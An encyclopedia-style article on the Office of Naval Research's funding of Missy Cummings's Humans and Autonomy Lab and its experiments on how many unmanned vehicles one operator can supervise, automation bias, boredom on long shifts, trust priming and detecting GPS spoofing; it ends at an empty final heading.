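# Office of Naval Research funding of Missy Cummings's Humans and Autonomy Lab

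## The lab, the Navy's research office and the record of grants

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people supervise automated vehicles such as drones, unmanned boats and self-driving cars. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds university and company research for the US Navy, has paid for part of that work since at least 2007. Cummings's laboratory was called the Humans and Automation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University. Both names are abbreviated to HAL. Cummings later became a prominent critic of self-driving cars, which raises the question of how far that criticism rests on the findings of the Navy-funded experiments.

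Cummings was a naval officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999 and one of the first women to fly fighters for the Navy. TEDMED's *Mary (Missy) Cummings*, a biography from her MIT years, lists a 1988 mathematics degree from the US Naval Academy, a 1994 master's in space systems engineering and a 2004 doctorate in systems engineering from the University of Virginia. Her doctoral thesis was on decision aids for military command and control. She then taught aeronautics at MIT, moved to Duke, and from October 2021 to January 2023 was senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. George Mason University hired her in 2023 as a professor and director of its autonomy and robotics center, as Klavon (2023) reported in *Missy Cummings Takes AI to New Heights at George Mason University*.

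Congress created ONR in 1946 to keep up the Navy's wartime ties with scientists. The office pays for outside research mostly through grants, which support a line of inquiry without requiring a product, and contracts, which buy specified work.

### Supervisory control

Human supervisory control is control at one remove. A person intermittently instructs and monitors a computer, and the computer runs the vehicle or process. An operator who clicks a point on a map and leaves the autopilot to fly there is exercising supervisory control; a pilot with a hand on the stick is not. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, took this definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan and used it to organize a review of research on drone operators. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle.)

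Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the operation of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost is motion control, which keeps the aircraft stable and flying. The middle loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times, and the avoidance of threats and no-fly zones. The outermost is mission management, in which someone watches the sensors and decides what the aircraft should be doing. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to hand-fly one aircraft has little attention left for its mission, let alone for a second aircraft. Cummings and her colleagues blame numerous crashes of the Predator, a large military drone, on operators who got these priorities wrong. Someone or something must also monitor the health of the whole system, which a busy operator tends to put off.

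Within each loop, a designer has to decide how much the computer may do alone. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for this in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues condensed it to six steps. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. Higher up, it lists every option, then only a selection of them. At the highest step it decides and acts without the person, and the disputed steps are those just below this one.

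Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. An automated planner might suggest sending a drone to a new target and wait for the operator to accept. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries worked this way in the Iraq war, and crews had about 15 seconds to overrule the computer.

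Management by consent requires a person to approve every decision, and with several vehicles the decisions can pile up faster than anyone can make them. Management by exception, in which the computer acts unless a person vetoes its choice, avoids this backlog but encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking whether it is right. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give the example of Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three people, after crews failed to veto the computer's choice. They date the incidents to 2004, although the Army report they cite is from 2003. They also mention confusing and often incorrect displays, and crews who admitted to lacking training, so automation bias was probably one cause among several.

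### Why the Navy was interested

In 2007 a Predator needed a crew of two, and so did the much smaller Shadow. The Pentagon wanted one person to run several vehicles. Its 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft called for research into the conditions under which one pilot could safely fly more than one aircraft at a time. The same year, a committee of the Naval Studies Board, which advises the Navy through the National Research Council, said that research on how people work with several unmanned systems was essential.

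The Navy's interest extended to boats and submersibles. *Aurora Flight Sciences Awarded Office of Naval Research Contract*, a company announcement carried by Shephard Media, describes software being developed to let teams of unmanned aircraft, surface boats and underwater vehicles divide tasks such as mine search, force protection and surveillance among themselves in coastal waters. Aurora was a Virginia aircraft company that worked closely with MIT. Jim Paduano, who led Aurora's autonomy work, expected a single operator eventually to take charge of many vehicles of different types.

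A plan like that depends on the operator as much as on the algorithms. Software can take over the flying and most of the routing, but the military still wanted a person to set goals and approve the release of weapons. The plan therefore required knowing how many vehicles that person could follow, and what happened to the person's attention when the software needed little input. Answering those questions took experiments on people, which HAL ran.

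### What the acknowledgments show

The record of ONR's support for Cummings is scattered across acknowledgments, library entries and university grant pages. For her MIT years, it starts with the 2007 review. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied how often planning software should offer an operator a new plan. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011), published in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*, examined whether human guidance improved the software's results. Two papers on boredom followed. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested audible alerts, and *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory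 Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reported on operators who had little to do during four-hour sessions.

The main document for the Duke years is a grant entry, Duke University's *Modeling the impact of increasing autonomy on core cognitive abilities*. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009), an MIT paper by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, belongs in the list as a contrast because another funder paid for its work on much the same problem.

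| Year | Work | Funding statement | Route of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, review of multi-drone control | "This research is partially funded by the Office of Naval Research" | ONR; route and other funders not given |
| 2009 | Crandall and colleagues, predictive model | "This work was funded by MIT Lincoln Laboratory" | Lincoln Laboratory, no mention of ONR |
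| 2010 | Cummings, Clare and Hart, scheduling | "This research was sponsored by Aurora Flight Sciences and the Office of Naval Research" | ONR and Aurora; award type not given |
| 2011 | Cummings, How and colleagues, human guidance of planners | "Office of Naval Research STTR under the guidance of Aurora Flight Sciences" | ONR small-business award led by Aurora |
| 2012 | Mkrtchyan and colleagues, alerts against boredom | None in MIT's summary entry | Probably ONR, by inference |
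| 2013 | Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, boredom | Aurora "under the ONR Science of Autonomy program"; ONR "under Code 34 and MURI [grant number N00014-08-C-070]" | Partly through Aurora, partly from ONR |
| June 2016 to November 2021 | Duke University, autonomy and cognitive abilities | "Awarded By Office of Naval Research" | ONR to Duke |
| July 2023 to September 2028 | Research at George Mason | $1.6 million (provisional) | ONR to George Mason |

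STTR stands for Small Business Technology Transfer, a federal program that pays a small company and a university or other nonprofit research institution to develop a technology together. The company holds the award and must do at least 40 percent of the work, and the research partner must do at least 30 percent. Phase I tests whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II develops it. Under an ONR STTR award, the Navy therefore pays Aurora, which passes on MIT's share.

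Aurora's announcement probably concerns the same stream of work, though it does not mention HAL or STTR. It describes a Phase II contract from ONR, following a Phase I that applied search-and-tracking methods from Aurora and MIT to coastal operations. Phase II would test these methods on the water with two real unmanned boats and several simulated aircraft. The contract centers on Aurora's "On-board Planning Module", and the simulation that Cummings, How and colleagues used also has onboard planning modules, which do the tactical planning. Olivier Toupet, one of their co-authors, had worked at Aurora. This is good evidence of shared technology and people, but it doesn't establish that one contract paid for both projects.

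Not every joint project with Aurora counts as Navy work. SatNews' *Spatial Robotic Research @ Aurora Flight Sciences Wins NASA Award* (2009) reported that Aurora, HAL and another MIT laboratory had won an STTR award from NASA for software to command a mixed team of mobile robots. The partners' proposal, with Toupet as principal investigator, offered to adapt their existing software, algorithms and human interfaces. The partners could evidently reuse tools from one agency's project in another's, so an acknowledgment to Aurora alone would not identify the original funder.

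The 2013 paper has the most complicated funding statement. Science of Autonomy is an ONR program for basic research on autonomous systems, and its support for this work came through Aurora. Code 34 is the ONR department concerned with human performance. MURI, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, is a Defense Department program that funds teams of researchers, usually from several universities, to work on a shared problem over several years. The experiment drew on all three kinds of Navy support, and the authors did not break down the cost among them.

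The award number printed in the boredom paper, N00014-08-C-070, seems to lack a digit. Such numbers consist of a code for the office (N00014 is ONR), the fiscal year, a character for the type of award and a four-digit serial. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example from the Science of Autonomy program, N00014-21-1-2759, which funded that work at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The boredom paper's number has only three digits in its serial. If the missing digit is the last one, there are ten candidates. The "C" is also puzzling, because it denotes a contract, whereas universities usually receive MURI money as grants, which have a "1" in that position. The number may belong to another award that the researchers or the journal conflated with the MURI.

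The evidence that ONR supported the 2012 alerting paper is weaker, because MIT's summary entry lists the authors, abstract and date but no funder. ONR support is still likely, because two of the paper's authors, Cummings and Mkrtchyan, also worked on the 2013 boredom paper, and both studies used long sessions in which one person supervised several simulated vehicles.

### Duke and George Mason

The Duke grant ran for five and a half years, from June 1, 2016, to November 30, 2021. Duke's public entry lists the grant's title, dates, sponsor and administering department, Electrical and Computer Engineering. It does not list the amount or the principal investigator, the researcher formally responsible for a grant.

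Cummings is nevertheless the obvious candidate for principal investigator. The biography in To the Best of Our Knowledge's *Mary "Missy" Cummings* includes an appointment in that department. The Duke Humans and Autonomy Lab's website described a project with ONR on how a system's level of autonomy should affect the skills and knowledge its operators need, which is very close to the grant's title. The project included an experiment on drone training, and Cummings co-wrote a paper on the same subject, *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, with Zhou, Zhu and colleagues. The grant almost certainly supported the lab, and it is fairly safe to infer that Cummings led the work.

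ONR's support continued at George Mason with a grant of $1.6 million for July 2023 to September 2028, or about $300,000 a year. The sum and dates are provisional until someone matches them to an award number or the university's announcement. If correct, the award would be large for George Mason. *Grants*, the university's running list of awards to its engineering faculty, includes several from ONR between February and May 2026, all to other researchers, with anticipated funding ranging from $25,000 to $840,636.

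### Whether the sums add up to a total

In 2009, Crandall and colleagues published a predictive model of one operator controlling two to eight unmanned vehicles, the same problem ONR was paying HAL to investigate. In their acknowledgments they thank only MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the Defense Department. The money may well have been military, but by their own account it was not a Navy grant. Anyone who inferred the funder from the subject matter would wrongly credit ONR, and the same may be true of other HAL reports.

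This record is not enough to establish how much ONR gave Cummings in total. Neither the MIT acknowledgments nor Duke's entry gives a sum. Counting papers would not help, because several may have drawn on one award and ONR only partly funded the 2007 review. Federal spending records would supply some of the missing figures, but searching them requires the right recipient or a complete award number. For the STTR work the recipient is Aurora, and the value of its contract would include the company's share as well as MIT's. The only award with a stated amount is the $1.6 million grant at George Mason, which began a decade after the last MIT paper in the table.

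## How many vehicles one person can supervise: the MIT experiments, 2007 to 2012

By 2007 several laboratories had put one person in charge of a group of simulated vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and two colleagues reviewed these studies in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and recorded the largest number of vehicles that an operator had controlled effectively in each. They also estimated how much of the work the computer had done in each of three control loops: motion, navigation and mission management.

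Cummings and her co-authors proposed that automation handle each vehicle's motion and routine navigation, because problems in an inner control loop make the loops outside it fail. The operator would deal with a single mission manager for the whole group.

All the studies had already automated the motion loop. The differences between them lay in the outer two.

| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
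|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no extra aids | Person alone | Person alone | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot for routes | Consent | Person alone | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Person alone | Consent | 2 |
| Drones with automated decision aids | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones that propose attack plans | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones suppressing air defenses | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
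| Flying munitions that search for targets | Fully automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

Operators managed one or two vehicles with little automation and four or five when the computer proposed actions for their approval. Cummings and her co-authors associated the jump to between eight and twelve with management by exception, in which the computer acts unless the operator intervenes, in either navigation or mission management. Their ratings suggest that the jump was tied more specifically to navigation, because the Tomahawk operators still approved mission decisions while the missiles navigated themselves. Missiles and munitions also fly one way at high speed, which leaves little time or fuel for a person to do more than pick a goal. The figure of twelve Tomahawks is therefore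 a poor guide to how many patrol aircraft one person could handle.

The comparison was rough in other ways. Every study used a simulator, and the reviewers assigned the automation ratings afterwards to experiments designed to answer other questions. The studies had no common measure of performance and mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator was coping. Apart from the air traffic study, they also used vehicles of a single type. Cummings and her co-authors therefore declined to name a maximum number of vehicles for any level of automation.

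In a simulation of the air-defense mission, Cummings and two other colleagues had penalized fuel use, missed targets and the delays that operators introduce. Performance was best with two to four aircraft and fell markedly beyond about five. The maximum number of aircraft an operator can control might therefore not be the most useful figure, since an operator might be able to control a fifth without improving the mission.

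A later experiment by another group, described in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, fits the middle of the table. Participants found three drones relatively manageable and had more difficulty with over six. Grouping the drones into teams helped because participants could direct a team without managing each member.

### The price of more automation

Adding automation may let one person supervise more vehicles, but it can also lead operators to accept the system's mistakes. The review's main warning was the Patriot shootdowns, in which crews had a veto and failed to use it. Laboratory results supported this warning. Cummings had found in 2004 that people were still likely to approve a computer's recommendations when the system was unreliable. In the study of combat drones that proposed their own attacks, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually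 right, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more things that were not targets.

The research did not settle whether consent or exception was better. One group found that consent gave the best performance, awareness and trust with up to four drones. Cummings and a colleague found that exception could improve performance when operators had to schedule and execute many tasks, and that performance under consent could fall sharply as workload rose. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reported a later experiment on identifying targets, in which performance was better and workload lower under both consent and veto than under two lower levels of automation. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and one participant wanted to confirm the drone's choices before it acted.

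### How OPS-USERS divided the work

HAL's next experiments used a simulation called OPS-USERS, short for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance. (A UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any type.) One operator supervised a mixed team of unmanned vehicles that searched an area for moving targets, tracked the ones it found and destroyed those that were hostile.

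The vehicles divided tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle calculated how much a task would improve the score of its own plan and bid that amount. Neighboring vehicles then exchanged bids, and the task went to the highest bidder. For example, if a new search task would add five points to a boat's plan and eight to a helicopter's, the helicopter would get it, without the boat needing the helicopter's position or its list of other tasks. The vehicles repeated the bidding and the exchange until no two of them claimed the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. The vehicles could also keep working and swap tasks if they lost contact with the operator.

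For searching, the software divided the map into cells and gave each a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle looked at a cell, the software updated the probability by the rule

p(new) = p(old) × (1 − f),

where f is the fraction of the cell that the vehicle observed. A cell with a probability of 0.4 thus drops to 0.2 after a vehicle has seen half of it. The software also spread probability into neighboring cells over time, because targets move. A vehicle with time to spare chose the path most likely to reveal something new, but it looked only four waypoints ahead. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the path, and a longer horizon would have been too slow for a planner that ran once a second.

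Because of this short horizon, a vehicle could keep searching nearby cells while a promising area on the far side of the map went unsearched. The operator could help by right-clicking on that area to create a search task, and the auction would then reassign vehicles to cover it.

The operator set goals of this kind but did not choose which vehicle would carry them out. When the software found a better plan, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current schedule with the proposed one. The operator could accept the proposal, keep the old plan, or drag in extra tasks to see whether the team could fit them in. At this level OPS-USERS worked by consent, meaning that no new plan took effect without the operator's approval. Clare, Cummings and colleagues explain in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling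 Algorithm* that the automation could not perform two of the operator's tasks, identifying targets and approving weapon launches. Refueling was entirely automatic.

### Who followed the prompts

In the main experiment, 31 participants each supervised a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. After about half an hour of training, they completed three 10-minute sessions, with prompts to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or roughly 20, 13 or 5 times a session. The planner could usually produce an improved plan every ten seconds, but the researchers held plans back to keep the intervals fixed.

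The experiment tested how often a person should reconsider the plan. This affects operator capacity, the number of vehicles one person can supervise with acceptable performance, because every review takes attention away from something else. The experiment could not measure capacity itself because it always used four vehicles.

Only nine participants followed the planner's prompts as instructed. The researchers called them "consenters", a slightly misleading name, because they agreed to look at the plans but changed about 30 percent of what the planner proposed. The other 22 were either "dissenters", who essentially ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who followed them some of the time.

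In their 2010 paper on the whole group, Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and so worsen performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans made themselves busier and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. The consenters performed better with less work. They also tended to have more video game experience, while poor performance was associated with negative attitudes toward drones.

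Some of the resistance may have been reasonable. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Andrew Clare, one of the experimenters, reported that about 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". The planner scored schedules by a formula its designers had fixed in advance, and participants could not change the formula when they disagreed with it. Engineers call such software brittle because it works well on the variables its designers anticipated but badly when something else becomes important.

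In later experiments with OPS-USERS, Clare (2013) found in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* that frequent gamers were prone to trust the automated planner too much. Gamers whom the researchers had primed to trust it less performed 10 percent better than gamers primed to trust it more. This is compatible with the earlier result, since the nine consenters had responded to the prompts but still changed nearly a third of the plans.

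### What human guidance added

In their 2011 paper, Cummings and colleagues asked whether the person improved on the planner. They compared the nine consenters with one operator who deliberately obeyed the planner in 27 trials, nine at each interval. This operator opened every new plan when prompted, accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never created a search task.

The nine consenters searched up to 30 percent more area. Their advantage was clear when the researchers made the planner start again every 30 or 45 seconds but disappeared at 120 seconds, mainly because the planner did better when the obedient operator approved plans less often. Vehicles searched when they had no other task, and longer gaps between plans delayed new tracking and attack tasks, which probably left more time for searching.

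The result for targets was stronger. The consenters found at least 20 percent more targets than the obedient operator at every interval, and up to 50 percent more. Searching a large area helps little if the vehicles look in the wrong places or never return to places that targets may have entered since. People seem to have been better at judging where to look and when to look again.

They made no detectable difference to the rest of the mission. The automation kept track of targets between 79 and 99 percent of the time, which left almost nothing to improve in the best cases, and operators could affect tracking only indirectly, by helping to find lost targets. The number of hostile targets destroyed also showed no statistically significant difference. Once a person had marked a target as hostile, the software needed no help to make the armed drone follow it and wait for permission to fire.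 A person still identified the target and decided whether to attack it, so these results don't show that the automation could have handled the whole job.

### How far to trust "up to 50 percent"

The researchers selected the nine consenters after the experiment, based on their behavior, and justified excluding the other 22 operators by saying that the nine had performed significantly better. Comparing only the best third of a group with a baseline will usually show a larger benefit than comparing everyone. The 50 percent figure was also the largest gain among three intervals.

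The selection matters especially to the Navy because none of the nine selected participants had military experience, and those who did tended to dislike unmanned vehicles. The main result therefore came from people who differed from the system's likely users, although better training or explanations of the planner's decisions might have changed how the military participants behaved.

Using a single obedient operator is easier to defend, because the role required almost no judgment about plans and using one person kept differences in reaction time out of the baseline. But the 27 trials came from one person, who presumably also had to identify targets and approve attacks, since the software could do neither. The experiment therefore compared two ways of supervising a planner, and the paper goes too far when it describes the baseline at one point as automation "left alone". A stronger test would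 have randomly assigned participants either to guide the planner or to obey it, and would have included all of them in the analysis.

The sessions also lasted only ten minutes, too short for fatigue to build up, and the enemy couldn't destroy any of the vehicles. Cummings and colleagues described the conditions as "admittedly narrow". The experiment is good evidence that a cooperative person can improve a search by a planner of this kind, but it does not establish that a typical operator would improve it by half, or at all over a full shift.

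### How busy the operators were

The researchers measured workload by utilization, the share of mission time an operator spent on tasks. They counted time spent creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapons, answering messages and comparing schedules. They did not count monitoring, so an operator who only watched the map had a utilization of zero.

Utilization for the nine consenters averaged 44 percent, or 4.4 minutes of activity in a 10-minute session. Earlier research, including a 1978 study of air traffic controllers, had suggested that performance can drop significantly above 70 percent. High utilization also went with longer waits for the operator's attention in the experiments Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) describe in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*.

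These figures don't show how many vehicles one person could supervise, because OPS-USERS operators didn't direct vehicles one by one. Their work came from targets, messages and new plans, so a fifth vehicle might add hardly any work, or a lot if it found many more targets. Four vehicles at 44 percent comes to 11 percent each, which would allow about six before the operator reached 70 percent, but only if each vehicle added the same amount of work. The 44 percent also describes only the best performers. The figure did not differ significantly between the three intervals, but with nine people the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the analysis of the whole group had found that rapid replanning did raise workload.

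### Giving operators more control

In a later experiment with 30 participants, some versions of OPS-USERS let the operator choose which goals the planner would pursue. Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine several goals, but Clare found no significant difference in overall mission performance or workload. Restricting operators to one goal at a time improved results on individual objectives, such as finding new targets, but also led to some violations of the rules of engagement, including attacks without permission.

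Letting operators control the prompts had a clearer effect on workload. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off. Each trial lasted 15 minutes and began with the interval set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants used the dial in 62 percent of the trials, and their utilization no longer differed significantly between the three starting intervals.

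The starting interval still affected the mission. Participants who began with prompts every 30 seconds found the fewest targets, even though they were free to slow down, while those who began at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile ones. People tended to stay near the interval they had been given, but most of those given the longest, two minutes, changed it. Clare and colleagues suspected that operators found this too long to wait between plans, possibly because they were bored.

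## Boredom, trust and deception: the work at MIT, Duke and George Mason, 2010 to 2026

The ten-minute experiments tested whether replanning gave operators too much to do, but one result suggested that operators could also have too little. When the planner prompted them only every two minutes, even the nine consenters reviewed plans more often than prompted. Hart (2010) took this as a sign that people have difficulty keeping to a low level of work in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Hart, a master's student under Cummings at MIT, credits ONR in the thesis with funding the research.

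Real crews already had this problem. Predator missions ran for 8 to 12 hours, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a pilot who described 90 percent of that time as "sheer boredom". In 2009 the crew of a Northwest Airlines flight overshot Minneapolis by 150 miles. Better automation could make such lapses more likely, because people would have less to do but would still have to step in when something went wrong.

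Psychologists often plot performance against workload as an upside-down U, called the Yerkes-Dodson curve, with poor performance at both ends. Earlier research had confirmed that performance drops when workload is high, and Hart set out to test whether it also drops when workload is low.

### Four hours with little to do

Hart ran 39 people through a four-hour session on OPS-USERS, the simulation from the earlier experiments, and got usable data from 30 because software failures spoiled the rest. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their earlier speed and took almost an hour to cross the map. The software made one of the four targets findable each hour, so nobody could finish early. It prompted each operator to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

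Participants sat in threes, as in a control room, but ran separate missions. Each had a second screen with internet access, and they could talk, eat, read or use their phones. The researchers left the room, filmed everything and later sorted each person's time into three states:

- Directed attention: the person watched or used the simulation and did nothing else.
- Divided attention: the person's eyes were on the simulation, but the person was also eating, talking or playing a game on the same screen.
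- Distracted attention: the person paid no attention to the simulation, for example while reading a book, sleeping or talking with their back to it.

Three coders agreed completely on the five videos used to check the method. The rules relied on visible behavior, which made them easy to apply, but someone who daydreamed while staring at the map would have counted as directed.

On average, participants were distracted 44 percent of the time, or about an hour and three-quarters. They spent 34 percent of the time in directed attention and 22 percent in divided attention. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then leveled off.

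The three groups were equally busy, however often they were prompted. Required tasks took less than 2 percent of the session, under five minutes, but operators kept themselves busy for 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes, by creating extra searches and reviewing plans without a prompt. As a result, the study could not compare levels of workload as planned, and Hart acknowledged that the design neither confirmed nor refuted the low-workload end of the Yerkes-Dodson curve.

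Hart nevertheless concludes that the curve does not hold for this kind of work, based on a comparison with the ten-minute experiment. No operator in that experiment destroyed every hostile target. Over a third of the four-hour operators did, although five destroyed none. But the four-hour operators had two hostile targets and the ten-minute operators had five, so the comparison is weak evidence about workload itself.

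It is less clear how reaction times changed. In the abstract of their 2013 paper on the experiment, Cummings and colleagues wrote that reaction times "generally decreased across the four hours", as did the ability to maintain directed attention. Read literally, this means people responded faster as their attention declined, perhaps through practice. The researchers may instead have meant that responses got worse. Hart's correlations don't settle this because they compare reaction times with workload. Operators with more required work took longer to answer messages and create requested searches.

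### What the best operators did

Hart looked closely at the eight best performers, scoring them on how quickly they found and destroyed targets, from zero (perfect) to eight (worst).

| Rank | Score | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
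| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| All 30 | | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The winner was a 19-year-old student who hardly spoke and watched the simulation for three-quarters of the session. The runner-up, about 1 percent behind, spent much of his session in a two-hour political debate with another participant, but he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. When he did, his debating partner looked at a project on her laptop instead of her own mission, and she did not make the top eight.

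Published accounts disagree on how distracted the top performers were. Cummings and colleagues write that four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time, but Hart's table shows only three. They also write that the runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the experiment, while Hart gives 37 percent. The 2013 paper may have scored or coded the participants differently. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 45 percent for the runner-up, apparently because they swapped his figures for directed and distracted attention.

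By any of these figures, a distracted person could do very well. Eight people can't show much more than that, especially when the researcher picks them by their results and then looks for what they had in common. We would also need to know how often the other 22 participants switched to tell whether switching helped the runner-up. Luck mattered too, since there were only four targets to find and a glance at the right moment could make a large difference.

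Across the whole group, attention seems to have helped. The operators who did best at destroying hostile targets were distracted 41 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who did worst. The correlation between directed attention and overall performance just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* went beyond this evidence in reporting that operators performed better with a little distraction. All the operators had access to distractions, so the experiment had no undistracted group for comparison.

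Six of the top eight performers had military experience, and six were not regular gamers. In the ten-minute experiment, the consenters had no military experience and tended to play more video games. These results suggest that different people may be suited to short, busy tasks and long, quiet shifts, though the groups are too small to establish this. Cummings told MIT News that conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon.

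### Alerts for wandering attention

If the runner-up did well because he kept looking back, a machine might prompt other people to do the same. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested this idea with nine MIT students, who each completed two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without. The researchers balanced which session came first, to avoid confusing the effect of practice with that of the alerts. The alerts were doorbell-like chimes played through wireless headphones, and they became more and less frequent in a regular cycle. The full paper credits ONR for funding, which MIT's summary entry doesn't mention.

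The alerts made no significant difference to performance, workload or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Most of the students were already paying attention, and some found it confusing to hear a chime while using the simulation. The students were distracted 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's experiment. They averaged 7.8 out of 28 on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, below a typical American score of about 10.5. The large gap in distraction between two groups doing much the same task is a reason not to treat "almost half the time" as a general figure for drone operators.

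The evidence for alerts comes from one participant, the least attentive of the nine. His attention rose and fell with the number of chimes, and he scored above the group average with alerts and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with alerts, which was his first. Inexperience might explain the lower score, but two sessions from one person are not enough to separate the effect of practice from that of the chimes. Mkrtchyan and colleagues concluded that the idea needed another test on people who have trouble sustaining attention.

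### Too much trust and too little

How often an operator needs to check the automation depends partly on how reliable it is. Too much trust leads to automation bias, but an operator with too little will reject good plans and do work the computer could do better. Training that simply builds confidence in the automation would therefore help distrustful operators but harm those who already trust it.

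In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) divided operators into three groups and primed each to a different level of trust in the automated scheduler before the mission began. The priming changed both the operators' initial trust and how it developed during the mission.

Gamers primed toward lower trust performed 10 percent better than those primed toward higher trust. This comparison does not show whether the priming helped the first group or hurt the second, which a designer would want to know. It also does not justify lowering everyone's trust, since the problem was specific to people who started with too much.

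The paper's abstract names no funder, and the use of the lab's existing simulation is not enough to make this a Navy-funded result.

### Checking a drone's position at Duke

At Duke, the lab studied what operators could do when an attacker had spoofed a drone's GPS signals. Drones usually use GPS satellites to find their position. In a spoofing attack, someone transmits false signals so that the drone miscalculates its position and steers off course. If the error grows slowly enough, the drone's own checks may miss it, and the operator's map will show the drone on its planned course.

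The camera, however, still shows the ground actually below the drone. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, a 2019 paper by Elfar, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, tested whether people could use this to catch an attack. Thirty-six participants each supervised a group of simulated drones in two missions, one with a high workload and one with a low workload. At random moments the software prompted them to check a drone's position. They opened its camera feed and judged whether the view matched the map at the reported location.

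The participants made 641 checks, and about 83 percent were correct. They compared road patterns in 59 percent of the checks and were wrong in 15.0 percent of those. They compared terrain in 24 percent of checks, with 20.4 percent wrong, and landmarks in 17 percent, with 19.3 percent wrong. The lower error rate for roads may be due to chance. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main patterns in how operators tried to detect attacks and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

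Those results show that a person can add a useful check. *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018), which probably describes the same experiment, reports a detection rate above 80 percent in 65 percent of sessions. But 17 percent of participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged an attack.

False alarms would also matter more outside the laboratory, where attacks are presumably rare. Suppose that one check in a hundred involves an attack and that operators are right 83 percent of the time, whether or not there is an attack. In 10,000 checks, they would catch 83 of the 100 attacks but also raise 1,683 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twenty would be real.

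Elfar and colleagues therefore worked on when and where to ask for help. They had people rate how similar pairs of locations looked and used the ratings to predict where a check was likely to succeed. Their planner chose routes and times for checks so that a diverted drone would probably end up somewhere that looked different from its reported position. When people compared images from these routes, those with enough time found the planner's safer locations harder to confuse with the target. Those under tight time limits showed no such difference and said they had often not inspected both images. The planner limited the number of checks, but its predictions did not account for an operator's skill or current workload.

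The paper credits two ONR grants and one from the National Science Foundation. Both ONR grant numbers contain the fiscal year 2017, so they probably don't refer to the Duke University grant that began in June 2016. The Navy helped pay for the research, but possibly through awards to one of Cummings's colleagues.

### Slow deception at George Mason

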